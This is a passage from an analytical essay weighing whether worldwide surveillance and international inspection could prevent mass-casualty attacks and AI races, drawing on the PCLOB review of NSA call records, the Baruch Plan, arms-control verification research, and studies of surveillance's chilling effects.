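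Ordinary breakdowns could use up that allowance. If the decisive act took only a moment, a tag that failed at random for 40 seconds a year would miss one such act in 800,000. Coverage would also have to be nearly complete. If one person in a thousand had no tag, about eight of the 8,000 plotters would be untagged, and even perfect software could not detect them.

The result depends heavily on the number of serious attempts, because the tolerable miss rate is roughly 1 per cent divided by that number. If only a tenth of the 8,000 plotters tried, the system could safely miss no more than one attempt in 80,000. If nine in ten of those attempts failed through incompetence, the limit would be one in 8,000. With only one capable plotter, a 99 per cent chance of detection would be enough. But new plotters would keep appearing. If another 8,000 made attempts every decade, a 99 per cent chance of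 surviving a century would require a miss rate of one in 8 million.

The chance of survival also depends on whether the system's failures are independent. If every plotter uses the same method, which the system either always recognises or never does, all the attempts succeed or fail together, so a 1 per cent chance of a blind spot leaves a 99 per cent chance of survival. This makes the requirement look much easier to meet, but somebody would have to be 99 per cent sure that the system could recognise a weapon nobody had ever used.

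Most weapons would not kill everyone at once. The table below covers the range of cases Bostrom considers equally likely. It again assumes 8,000 independent attempts and defines devastation as 1.2 billion deaths (15 per cent of 8 billion people).

| Deaths per successful attack | Successful attacks needed for devastation | Highest miss rate that gives a 99 per cent chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
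| 1 million | 1,200 | 1 in 7 |
| 10 million | 120 | 1 in 80 |
| 100 million | 12 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 54,000 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 in 800,000 |

A detector that catches 99 per cent of attempts is good enough in the first two cases and far too weak in the other three. Even a detector that is good enough by this standard could allow enormous loss of life, since 80 successful attacks that each killed 10 million people would kill 800 million.

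### The record of bulk collection

The best public evidence on watching a whole population comes from the United States. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent bipartisan agency with access to classified material, reviewed the programme after NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013.

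According to PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), analysts started from a number that one of 22 designated officials had approved because of a reasonable suspicion of terrorism. They could then search five years of records for everyone who had been in contact with that number, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each telephone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would reach a million telephones.

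The intelligence agencies had listed 54 successes from this programme and another, and 12 involved the telephone records. PCLOB examined all 12 and sorted them into categories, some of which overlap.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
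| Arguably helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack. The journalist James Ball, who reported on Snowden's documents for *The Guardian*, gives the sum as $8,500 in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026). PCLOB thought the FBI might have found the suspect anyway. The board found no threat to the United States where the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

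Bulk telephone records contributed little to stopping the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, though officials had often cited the case as a success for bulk collection. The NSA was already monitoring an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan when it intercepted emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI traced the sender, Najibullah Zazi, to the Denver area, watched his home around the clock and followed him to New York. Zazi later said that he and his associates gave up when they learned of the investigation. The telephone records only corroborated information about an accomplice whom investigators already knew about and arrested months later.

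This is strong evidence that the programme added little to targeted investigation, but weaker evidence about total surveillance. The NSA had only call records, and its searches began with suspects, so it wasn't looking for unknown plotters across the whole population. PCLOB cautioned that intelligence work is cumulative, and that a tool can be valuable without supplying the decisive clue. Still, the agencies were under great pressure to defend the programme, so these 12 cases were presumably among the best they had.

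Congress ended the indiscriminate collection in 2015 and required narrower orders. PCLOB later reported that 14 such orders produced 434 million records on more than 19 million telephone numbers, or about 1.4 million numbers per order. Most of those numbers probably belonged to people two steps away from the original suspect. So even a search that starts with one suspicious person can quickly include many people who have nothing to do with the case.

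In *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the civil liberties lawyer Cindy Cohn argue that the problem is wider than one programme. They write that the US national security community has never published a full analysis of the costs and benefits of mass surveillance, and that Flock, a company that sells licence-plate cameras to police forces, treats database matches as if they were solved crimes. Schneier and Cohn have long opposed mass surveillance, and secrecy can hide successes as well as failures, but the lack of a proper evaluation after 25 years is hard to excuse.

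There is even less public evidence about newer systems. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to analyze vast amounts of data, probably in part to map relationships and identify targets. They do this almost entirely in secret, so outsiders cannot do the kind of case-by-case check that PCLOB did.

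### Why a dangerous act can look ordinary

A camera records what people do, but whether an act is criminal often depends on why they do it. A scientist who grows a virus to test a vaccine may use the same equipment and follow the same steps as one who intends to release it. A surveillance system that flags those steps would flag the whole field of research, but one that waits for the step that differs may leave the police only seconds to respond. Angry talk is also a poor guide, because far more people say they want to destroy the world than try to.

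Dangerous knowledge is no easier to identify than dangerous intent. Thousands of students may learn a technique that one of them later misuses, and when they learn it, that student looks no different from the rest. A person's reading and training can show that they are capable of an attack, but if mass destruction were easy, nearly everyone would be capable of one.

Engineers would also have to specify what the software should look for. A bank can train a fraud detector on many past frauds, but no past attack has destroyed civilisation, so there are no examples to train on. Engineers could train a detector on simulated attacks if they already understood the weapon. They would then face Szilard's problem, because a precise list of warning signs is also a partial set of instructions, and the officers who review the alarms would need to understand it. If a million officers reviewed alarms and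 one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the staff would on average include one such person.

A list of known dangers would not include a weapon that nobody has thought of yet. The surveillance system could still flag unusual behaviour, but most unusual behaviour is harmless. The system's measured detection rate on known dangers is weak evidence of how well it would detect an unknown one.

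### What AI changes

Most of the disappointing record comes from a time when agencies could collect far more data than they could analyse. Ball argues that existing language models can combine many sources and analyse them in real time, so pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader likewise says AI has made it trivial to build profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points.

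The US Treasury's financial crimes unit, for example, receives about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image data. If each report were 5,000 tokens long and an AI model cost ten cents per million tokens, the model could read a year's reports for about $2,000. Even at a hundred times that price, it would cost only $200,000.

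Video costs more to analyze. In a March 2026 essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that monitoring the United States' surveillance cameras, which number about 100 million, would cost about $30 billion a year. This assumes that a model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame and ten cents per million tokens. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold every year.

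The estimate is about $315 per camera per year. With one tag on each of 8 billion people, the analysis alone would cost $2.5 trillion a year. A tenfold fall in price would cut this to about $32 a person, well below the $140 a year that Bostrom allows for the whole system. But one frame every ten seconds could easily miss a quick hand movement, and one frame a second would cost ten times as much. Even so, if prices fall even roughly as fast as Patel expects, the cost of analysis will soon stop being a serious obstacle.

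The evidence on accuracy is less impressive. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) compared language models with lists of keywords as a way to find posts about opioids. The models consistently did better overall, mainly because they found more of the relevant posts, but this sometimes came with more false alarms. (The researchers support this kind of monitoring only for public health across a population, and strongly oppose its use to profile or prosecute individuals.)

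Operators can also adjust a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but then it misses more targets. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a security study, tested classifiers that try to identify conversations on a sensitive topic, and projected their performance with 10,000 other conversations for every target. For 17 of the AI models tested, the classifiers would raise almost no false alarms at settings that caught 5 to 20 per cent of the targets. That might be enough for a secret police force, which can frighten people without catching every dissident, but a system meant to prevent the end of the world would miss at least four in five plotters.

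*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports that the better monitors for misuse of AI systems score well when allowed a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. It also notes that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark. Applied once to everyone in the world, a 10 per cent rate would allow 800 million false alarms. The better monitors may also do well at a much lower rate, but these scores don't show that they can.

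But a flag doesn't have to lead to an arrest. Suppose the system applies two further checks to everyone it flags, and each check keeps 99 per cent of the remaining plotters and clears 99 per cent of the remaining innocent people.

| | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are right | Plotters missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 7,920 | 8 million | 0.1 per cent | 80 |
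| After one check | 7,841 | 80,000 | 9 per cent | 159 |
| After two checks | 7,762 | 800 | 91 per cent | 238 |

Two fairly good checks turn a nearly useless alarm into one that is right nine times in ten. This largely answers the base-rate objection, and AI reduces the labor the checks require. If the first screening produced 8 million false alarms a day, an automated check would reduce them to 80,000. At an hour each, 10,000 officers could review these in an eight-hour shift. Serious suspicions would take longer to investigate (more than 100 agents from the FBI's Denver office worked on Zazi's case), but there would be far fewer of them. When suspicion is weak, Bostrom suggests only denying suspects access to the equipment they would need, which is a much smaller injustice than prison.

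The drawback is in the last column. Each check wrongly clears some plotters, so the number missed rises from 80 to 238.

Cross-referencing can reduce both kinds of error if a plot has several visible steps. Suppose there are six, and the system detects each one 90 per cent of the time, with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate. If one alarm is enough to flag someone, the system misses only one plotter in a million, which would meet the one-in-800,000 requirement, but it flags 48 million innocent people. If it requires two alarms, it misses about one plotter in 18,000 and flags only about 120,000 innocent people, or roughly 15 per plotter, well within Bostrom's limit of a hundred.

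These results are so good because they assume that the errors are independent, and I expect the reply to be weakest on that assumption.

A vaccine laboratory may carry out five of the six steps every week, so its staff would set off several alarms together. Likewise, if a plotter's work resembles ordinary research at one step, it probably does at the others too.

Human review has a related weakness. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems that governments use for surveillance, policing and similar purposes, in countries including the United States, Britain and China. One problem they identify is that users comply with the safeguards so poorly that human oversight stops working. An officer who has seen thousands of false alarms may start approving or dismissing alerts without examining them, and the later checks would then add much less than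 the table suggests.

### Which dangers it could stop

Total surveillance has the best chance against a known method that takes several visible steps and does limited damage each time. "Easy nukes" fits this description fairly well once the first bomb has gone off. The ingredients are everywhere, but software could look for the particular arrangement that makes a bomb. A detector that caught 99 per cent of 8,000 bombs would miss about 80. If each of those killed a million people, about 80 million would die, a toll comparable to that of the Second World War, but civilisation would probably survive.

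Surveillance could also discourage some people who don't fear punishment. Zazi was preparing to attack the subway but stopped when he learned the authorities were watching him. Someone willing to die for a plot may still see no point in one that is bound to fail. If most plotters reasoned like this, there would be far fewer attempts, and a higher miss rate would be acceptable.

A pathogen that takes weeks of laboratory work and kills 100 million people is a harder case. The system would have to miss no more than one attempt in 1,500, which the two-alarm rule achieves if its assumptions hold. But it would also have to distinguish the plot from legitimate biology. Narrower controls are also more likely to catch a plot that depends on laboratories and specialised supplies than one that doesn't.

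Total surveillance is unlikely to reliably stop attacks with a weapon that can kill billions in a single use, especially if preparing it is quick, looks like ordinary work or relies on an unknown method. Surveillance might still prevent a catastrophe if only a handful of people ever tried. Against thousands of attempts, it would need a miss rate between one in 54,000 and one in 800,000, and no public evidence suggests that any existing system comes close. Proving that a new system was good enough would also be very hard. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it missed fewer than one plot in 800,000, testers would have to stage about 2.4 million realistic plots, and the system would have to catch every one.

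## Why states and large companies are harder to watch than individuals

Governments are harder to watch than individuals because they can refuse to let anyone look, and they command the police who would run a surveillance system on their territory. If everyone in the United States, Russia and China wore one of Bostrom's tags, those three governments could exempt their own laboratories or doctor the recordings. Outsiders can watch a great power only if it consents or someone stronger forces it to. In some respects, a government's secret weapons programme should still be easier to find than a lone plotter, because a large programme leaves more traces and the world has only about 200 governments, which keeps false alarms manageable.

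### Who would create the inspector?

An international body that could enter any laboratory in the world and overrule any government would be meant to make up for a lack of cooperation between states, but creating it seems to require that same cooperation. The great powers would have to work together closely on a matter of vital national security, and if they could do that, they would hardly need the body.

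Such a body may still be possible, because agreeing to be bound is easier than holding back voluntarily. Residents who would never chip in for street lights may all vote for a tax that pays for them. Likewise, two racing powers that both prefer joint restraint to the race would both accept an enforcer that bound them at the same moment. But they can't be bound all at once, because governments hand over weapons, materials and information in steps that take months or years. Until the last step, each has to trust the other without an enforcer, so the circularity returns during the transition.

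Cooperation could start with a few countries and grow. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) gives two examples. Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 190 signatories. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began with the G7 countries and now has 40 members.

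Neither example shows cooperation growing into a power over its founders. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and imposed intrusive inspections on the other members. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. That is a warning, but there have been too few such technologies to conclude that an agreement is impossible.

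The alternative is for one dominant power to impose the system. The United States had its best chance between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept international control or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

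The United States was in no position to carry out the threat. It had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners didn't know where to aim them. They expected a war in which the Soviet army would occupy much of Europe, and the American public was tired of fighting. Imposing the system does avoid the circular problem, since it needs no rival's consent. But it would take an enormous military lead, risk the kind of war the system is meant to prevent, and leave one great power that nobody inspects.

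### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to creating such a body in 1946. In March, a group of consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the US State Department. They concluded that inspection alone would not provide security, partly because inspectors would constantly have to argue with governments about which nuclear work was peaceful.

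The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out all the dangerous work. A government that ran its own uranium mine would be in breach, whatever reason it gave. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no government would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil.

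President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. Baruch kept most of the proposal but added that violators would be punished swiftly and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the last stage.

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and only then consider how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

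Each order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs and could abandon the agreement. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

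Moscow later softened its position slightly. In November 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin agreed that the Soviet proposal should include permanent international inspection bodies, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Soviet officials were less accommodating in private. The US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* quotes the diplomat A. A. Sobolev telling one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without any outside control.

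On 31 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The negotiations show that the transition is a real problem, because neither side could find an order of steps that was safe for both. But this problem may not have caused the failure. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it.

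Neither government was very frightened of an arms race, either. Stalin thought he could catch up, and many American officials expected to stay ahead for years. So the case is weak evidence of what two governments would do if both believed that a race could destroy them.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Even governments that want an agreement may have no safe way to check that it is being kept. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two rival states, one of which could arm in secret. The other monitors it and can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. A deal spares both sides the burden of arming and responding, so there is always something to gain from one, but it has to meet two requirements.

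An agreement between states needs enough transparency that the risk of being caught deters each state from cheating. It needs more if a secret programme could succeed quickly or would greatly change the balance of power. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is therefore easier to monitor than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much less when each side is allowed a hundred.

Spies and satellites sometimes provide enough information to check whether a state is keeping an agreement. When they don't, the state has to admit inspectors, who may also learn where its defences are weak. To meet the security requirement, the inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own arms than by keeping the agreement.

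These requirements can conflict, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose B complies only if A has more than a one in three chance of catching a violation, as in the earlier example of a race. A gets 3 by keeping the deal and would get 1 from a conflict if it had no inside information. Inspection raises A's payoff from a conflict in proportion to the chance of detection.

| A's payoff from conflict if inspection were perfect | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
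|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 | Yes |
| 9 | More than 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 | No |

In the second case, both sides would be better off with a deal, but any inspection good enough to reassure A would also tempt A to attack.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspection revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a cheat would face the same response as a state that armed openly with no deal, so neither side would lose anything by signing. On this view, distrust prevents agreement only when inspection also exposes valuable secrets. Inspectors can most easily avoid exposing secrets when the banned activity is large, slow, unlike civilian work and located away from military bases. For example, a ban on producing fissile material (the explosive core of a nuclear weapon) mainly requires access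 to a few big plants, while a ban on assembling weapons from it could require access to many bases.

Their clearest evidence that a state with nothing to hide may still refuse inspection comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security service that guarded him. The inspectors could not leave out that service, because it had also hidden weapons work. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with them. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United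 States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman believe that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered the regime, and that there would then have been no war. I doubt that inspections would have prevented the war, because the United States had made Saddam's removal official policy in 1998, and proof that he had disarmed would not have removed him.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Ministers worried that France would discover the shortage and stop relying on Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. This harm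 from exposure differs from the danger in the model, since France was an ally and not a likely attacker.

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated twice over the same medium-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere, at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later decided that the proposal would expose too many American secrets.

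In the second round, the negotiators settled for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would reveal whether a departing missile was of a banned type without showing the design of the others. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987. The new inspection plan probably helped, but Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, so it is hard to know how much the plan contributed.

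Another explanation of Cold War arms control, from *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), is that the superpowers used it partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of the world. Both explanations could be right, since governments need a reason to want an agreement before they worry about how to verify it.

Coe and Vaynman's evidence from three cases supports the conclusion that fear of exposure has repeatedly blocked inspections that governments thought an agreement needed. The cases matter because their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this figure doesn't show that the trade-off caused that spending.

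### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no provision for inspections. Emery‑Xu and colleagues explain that the signatories thought verification was impossible but signed anyway, because they didn't consider violations a critical threat. British analysts had judged that biological weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of the hydrogen bomb. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

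The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation the government set up soon after signing and presented as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. American officials suspected the truth, but Western scientists argued about the cause for more than a decade.

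The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American teams visited several sites in 1991, but their hosts were evasive. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme had existed. Russia then agreed to let Britain and the United States visit more sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Western inspectors never got into the main military laboratories.

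A great power hid a huge violation for nearly two decades, even though foreign intelligence services were looking for signs of one. This is strong evidence against relying on signed treaties and intelligence agencies when the forbidden work resembles ordinary medicine. It is much weaker evidence against inspection, because the convention provided for none. It also does not show that regular inspections would have worked, since the visitors in 1991 were allowed to see so little.

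The case also suggests that watching citizens can make it harder to watch their government. The Soviet Union's security service, one of the most intrusive in the world, helped keep the programme secret. A defector revealed it, just as the defection of Saddam's son-in-law exposed parts of Iraq's weapons programmes that inspectors had missed. A government that watched its own scientists around the clock would have a much better chance of stopping defectors before they reached the border.

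### Companies

The circularity argument mostly doesn't apply to companies, because governments can already inspect and punish them, but the trade-off does. An inspector who can tell whether a laboratory is making a weapon may also learn how it makes its most profitable drug. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information.

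Companies are hardest to watch when their own government doesn't want to watch them. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that countries sometimes write national security exemptions into their rules, and that governments may cut corners if they think strict standards will make them lose a technological race. They cite the French AI company Mistral, which lobbied for looser regulation of general-purpose AI by arguing that tighter rules would hold back European firms.

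Still, they expect an agreement covering only companies to be easier to verify than one covering states, because a government could let an outside body inspect its companies without opening its military sites. That advantage shrinks once a government treats a company's work as part of its defence programme.

### Who checks the overseer?

A neutral inspector could in principle solve the problem of exposure. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything but reports only whether the state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and keep the rest secret, and Iraq had good reason not to. (Technical methods can also limit what an inspector learns, as with the missile sensor.)

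If the overseer could also compel a great power to obey, it would be one of the most powerful actors in the world. Governments would want to know who appointed its officials and what would stop them from abusing their position. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation in 1946, wrote that any international body controlling atomic energy would in reality probably be American. A second body could watch the first, but it would need oversight too.

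Having the parties monitor one another partly solves the problem of who monitors the monitors. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites, and neither answered to a higher authority. An international body that only counts and reports needs little power of its own, because governments decide what to do about its findings.

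Mutual inspection is safer because it gives no one the power to overrule a great power. If containing a danger required that power, mutual inspection would not be enough, and we would again face the whole problem of who checks the overseer.

### An international monopoly

One alternative is to put the dangerous technology under a single international body, as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed for atomic energy. Emery‑Xu and colleagues consider the same idea for advanced AI and argue that it would need less invasive monitoring than an agreement that leaves the technology in national hands. If countries keep large data centres but promise not to train certain AI systems, inspectors have to find out what the computers are used for. If only the international body may have computers on that scale, inspectors only have to check that nobody else has them. The body would probably need to control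 the supply of advanced chips, much as the report's proposed Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium.

States would lose sovereignty to the body. A state or group of states might capture it and use the technology against everyone else, which poorer countries would have particular reason to fear. To guard against this, Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that the body's computers could require a digital key from each major power before starting a large training run. They also suggest that the body could build its data centres where any major power could easily attack them. Destroying the data centres would stop the work, but only if a government noticed the takeover before the body had used the technology or moved it elsewhere.

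Under a monopoly, inspectors therefore need to see fewer secrets, but governments have to trust the overseer with much more. The circularity also remains, because countries would still have to hand over their technology in steps, and in 1946 they failed to agree on those steps.

Emery‑Xu and colleagues think AI might be different because it may naturally concentrate in a few hands, so a monopoly could emerge without a major treaty. But that monopoly might belong to a company or a single state. They also warn that if fairly modest AI systems could help people make biological weapons, the world would need wider monitoring, because controlling only the most advanced systems would not be enough.

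The blogger Signore Galilei concludes in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has operated since 1957 with much less power than Baruch wanted, is some support for this.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Another alternative, deterrence, needs no treaty or overseer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states can deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

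They reason that a country racing towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) threatens its rivals because it may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the system, and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to stop the project. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt the training of its models, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. If every government expects this response, none should race to build superintelligence.

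Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments build data centres far from cities, allow some transparency into them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

The proposal avoids the circularity, since a country can spy on its rival without the rival's consent. But nuclear deterrence guards against an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas AI research advances gradually and no obvious event marks a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the hardest problems, and say that technical fixes alone won't solve them. Without a clear threshold, one government may cross a line it didn't know existed, or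 another may put off responding until it is too late.

Sabotage may also fail, or cause only a short delay. Suppose spies have a 70 per cent chance of discovering a project in time, and sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a discovered project, so that together they stop it 42 per cent of the time. That would be enough to deter the cheat in the earlier race, but a government that went ahead anyway would still succeed 58 per cent of the time.

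The target can lower the odds of a successful attack by hiding its computers, dispersing them or putting them underground. Deterrence works only if each country leaves its most valuable projects open to attack, and a country that fears attack has a strong reason to protect them. Transparency raises Coe and Vaynman's trade-off again, because information that reassures a rival also reveals where to strike.

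Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. A government might reasonably doubt that its rival would take that risk, so the threat may not deter it. Cyberattacks are less dangerous, but the damage they do is easier to repair, and they are harder to use as a clear warning.

Finally, the strategy depends on good intelligence, and the record is poor. American intelligence failed to discover the extent of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, then wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. In a world that relied on sabotage, an undetected dangerous project could be completed, and a false alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another.

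## What surveillance does to the people watched

Even if total global surveillance worked and every official running it obeyed the rules, it could still harm the people it watched. They might avoid lawful reading, conversations and meetings for fear of drawing attention, and they might trust one another less. They would also live at the mercy of whoever controlled the recordings, which the philosopher Philip Pettit would count as a loss of freedom even if nobody misused them. Researchers have measured the effects on behaviour and trust in real countries, though only for partial systems, while the case against living at someone's mercy is mostly philosophical.

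### Domination and interference

Pettit calls it domination when one person can interfere in another's choices at will. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master might never give an unwelcome order, but the slave does as he likes only because the master lets him.

Suppose the police in one town search Anna's flat for stolen goods and find nothing. A judge had to approve the search, Anna can sue if the officers lied to get the warrant, and voters can change the law. The police interfered with her, but she is not at their mercy. In another town, the police chief can read anyone's messages without permission and without leaving a trace. He is a decent man and has never read Ben's, but Ben's privacy depends entirely on the chief's good nature. If Ben wants to write an article about police corruption, he has a reason to hesitate that Anna doesn't have.

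The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that the probability of interference is what matters. If the chief would certainly never read Ben's messages, Ben has lost very little, and if the chief might read them, the risk of interference already accounts for the loss. This is a good objection to counting domination as a harm separate from the risk of abuse. It matters less for a system meant to last for generations, because nobody can be sure how officials not yet born will behave.

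Domination is also the main harm of the standby system that Bostrom considers building in advance and leaving off. Cameras that record nothing would probably change people's behaviour very little after the first few months, but whoever could turn them on would have power over everyone in range. Requiring several independent parties to agree before the cameras are turned on would help, especially if the people under the cameras could remove those parties from office, but that would be hard to arrange worldwide. If stronger countries imposed the system on a reluctant one, its citizens would be in Ben's position no matter how honest the officers were.

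### Lawful things people stop doing

Lawyers say that surveillance has a chilling effect when it deters people from doing things they have a right to do. People would have reason to hold back even if the watchers followed every rule, because a system that screens billions of people would produce a great many false alarms. Someone curious about viruses could reasonably decide not to read an article about them rather than risk a visit from an inspector.

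Newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents about the NSA in June 2013. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles about terrorism. He chose 48 topics, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He counted the monthly views of each article from January 2012 to August 2014, about 81 million in total.

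Views dropped by about 30 per cent immediately after the revelations. Without the article on Hamas, which attracted huge numbers of readers during two conflicts in Gaza, the drop was just under 25 per cent. But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 per cent that month, so roughly 10 percentage points of the drop could be due to surveillance. Views of articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and ports, fell by only 2 per cent. Views of articles about security agencies fell by 7 or 19 per cent, depending on the statistical method, and neither drop was statistically significant.

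The timing fits a chilling effect, but the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 presumably increased interest in terrorism, and some of the drop may be that interest fading. The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Penney found that the terrorism articles went from gaining about 41,000 views each month to losing about 26,000, but this reversal appears only when he excludes the Hamas article. He also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid these topics if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

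Other studies that Penney discusses had mixed results. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after June 2013. Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, and found that people changed their habits only briefly. In an experiment on embarrassing disclosures online, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign of chilling, although their participants risked exposure to other people rather than to a government.

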